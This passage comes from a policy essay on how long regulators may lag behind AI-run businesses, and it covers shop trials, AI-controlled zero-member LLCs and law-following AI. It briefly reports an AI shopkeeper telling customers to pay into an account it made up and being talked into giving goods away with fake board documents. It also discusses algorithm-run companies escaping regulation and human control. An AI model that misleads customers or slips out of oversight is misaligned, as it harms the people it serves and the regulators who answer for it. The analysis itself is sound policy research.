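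The variables don't include how long each agency took to gain its powers, so we can't use the ranking to forecast a lag. It could even mislead forecasters. The CFTC is in the 99th percentile, but it couldn't regulate swap dealers, the subject of its highest-scoring regulation, until more than a decade after Brooksley Born proposed doing so. Anderson-Samways and colleagues deliberately looked for extreme cases, which is sensible for designing a regulator, but forecasting also requires ordinary and failed cases.

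### AI managers on trial

Tests of AI-run businesses have so far been small. In spring 2025, Anthropic let its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

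Later that year Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive. The losses mostly stopped, but the AI managers were ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in their newsroom and used fake board documents to get it to give its goods away.

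Models have improved a lot since then, so these failures are weak evidence of what AI managers can do now. The trials better show how much still depended on people, who supplied the money, handled the goods and noticed the illegal contract.

They also show that wide use is still in the future. Its arrival may be hard to recognize, because a company register lists directors and addresses but does not record whether a person or a program sets the prices. A government could also gain effective powers before AI-run firms become common, in which case there would be no lag, as with British airlines in 1919.

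### Companies without human controllers

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own a shop or sign a lease in its own name. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposes a way around this using a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules by agreement. One person forms an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. That person then withdraws, and the company, which now has no members, still has to follow the program.

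If the technique works, it is because contracts are so flexible. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable state of an algorithm. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern 2019) argues that software could in this way make contracts, own property and go to court. American courts usually govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. One permissive state might therefore make the technique available across the country, as New Jersey did for holding companies.

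Critics expect courts to prevent AI systems from running LLCs that have no members. Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, and a judge might not let an operating agreement override that rule. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) answers several such objections, including the suggestion that judges will intervene because they fear robots taking over.

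*Algorithmic entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can legally put an algorithm in control of a company. In a longer article, LoPucki argues that such companies would make AI considerably more dangerous. They would probably do best in crime at first, because there would be no human to arrest. They could move quickly to another jurisdiction if one government tried to regulate them, and governments that compete for company registrations would have little reason to be strict. American authorities often don't know who controls the companies they register. A law enacted in January 2021 was meant to change that by making companies report their human owners, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

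Bayern is less worried. The American Law Institute's description of his book on the subject says that companies run entirely by non-human agents are "not as scary" as they might sound. But the dispute concerns an extreme case. Most early AI-run organizations will probably have human owners and directors who leave the decisions to software.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Existing law already binds the owners of AI-run organizations. An American freight broker needs a federal registration and a $75,000 bond, whether a person or a program chooses its carriers. Carriers that the broker fails to pay can claim against the bond. Banks, insurers and airlines also need licenses, which regulators can suspend without first proving who made a bad decision. Each of the older industries began with fewer public bodies able to give its firms orders.

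In automated trading, regulators can penalize a company for trades that no person chose to make. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders and lost the company more than $400 million in under an hour. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year under a rule on controls that it had adopted in 2010.

But most of regulators' existing powers concern what a firm does, not how it makes decisions. A transport regulator can act against a broker that cheats its carriers, but it may have no authority to require that a human be able to stop the broker's software. Existing law could therefore end the lag for familiar harms but not for harms that come from a lack of human control.

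Warnings have also come early. Bayern published his technique more than a decade ago, and in February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most advanced robots. The recognition lag could therefore be negative, as it was for crypto exchanges and generative AI in the EU.

An early warning can't do much about the other two lags, though. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites two computer scientists who predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible method of making them safe. Companies have since put these agents on the market without such a method. The article calls it naive to assume that the legal system will adapt by itself.

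### Reasons to expect a longer lag

The strongest reason is that law usually works through people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law regulates even corporations by regulating the humans who act for them. If a director orders a clerk to falsify an invoice, the clerk may be personally liable and so has a good reason to refuse. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes this as a basic assumption of the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A program doing the clerk's job lacks that reason, because it has no legal duty of its own and does not fear prison.

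O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on AI agents directly and require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high. They would keep developers and owners liable, but consider that liability a weak safeguard in some areas, especially government, where officials often have immunity. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues still described such systems as "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, so the idea is far from becoming a statute.

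Criminal liability is also hard to prove. Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that AI systems fit neither concept well because they act independently without being legal persons. They propose a new legal fiction for judging such conduct. Until courts or legislatures adopt something like it, the owner of an AI-run firm can plausibly say that he neither knew about nor intended what the firm did.

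Speed makes old rules less effective. On the day of the flash crash, American exchanges had a rule that would have stopped all trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. The index fell 9.16% at its worst, so the rule never applied, even though some individual shares moved far more. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging when AI systems take them at great speed or in huge numbers. Legislators did not write existing laws with billions of such agents in mind, or organizations made up of them. If a regulator needed four years to win a case, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did in the 1890s, an AI-run business would have changed its methods many times before the case ended.

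Political influence could also lengthen the decision lag. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve human interests partly because they need human workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI replaces most human labor, that need weakens, and so does people's power to object. A company without staff can still spend its profits on lobbying, but it has no employees who could leak internal documents, as Frances Haugen did with Facebook's research on teenagers.

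This argument is theoretical, since no country has an economy like that. A more modest version fits the historical cases. Securities firms and swap dealers held off federal regulation for years while their markets were profitable. AI-run firms that make money and pay taxes might do the same, and might become important to the economy before anyone in government has studied them. But workers who lose their jobs to these firms could still vote for restrictions, and human-run competitors would have a reason to lobby for them, as the railroads did against trucks.

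The two sets of reasons apply to different firms. In an industry that already requires licenses, such as banking, the lag may be very short because a regulator can make human control a condition of the license. An online business that needs no license, holds few assets and can move abroad is more like an early crypto exchange. There is no good reason to expect a lag shorter than the historical median for such firms, and it could be longer, given LoPucki's points about migration and hidden control.

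### Eight years, or 24 doublings

The past lags are measured in years, but AI may change much more in a year than cars or railroads did. One way to allow for this is to measure the lags in improvements in AI capability instead. Researchers track the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months.

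Take a lag of eight years, longer than four of the ten past cases and shorter than the other six. At one doubling every four months, it would contain 24 doublings:

8 × 12 / 4 = 24

2²⁴ ≈ 16.8 million

There would be 15 doublings in Gwern's half a decade and 11 in the EU's 44 months for generative AI. If a law took that long to take effect, companies could easily have stopped using the systems it was written for.

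These numbers assume that the doubling time stays the same for eight years, so they are not a forecast. METR, a research organization that measures task length, put the doubling time at about seven months in 2025. At that rate, eight years would bring fewer than 14 doublings, an increase of about 13,000-fold instead of 16.8 million-fold.

The larger figure also has no clear meaning. If an AI system starts with tasks that take a person one hour, 24 doublings bring it to tasks that take 16.8 million hours, or more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Nobody has a set of such tasks to test it on. The tests are also mostly programming and similar computer work, and a system that can complete very long programming tasks may still be bad at running a shop. The number of AI-run firms will also depend on costs, customers and the law, as well as on what the systems can do.
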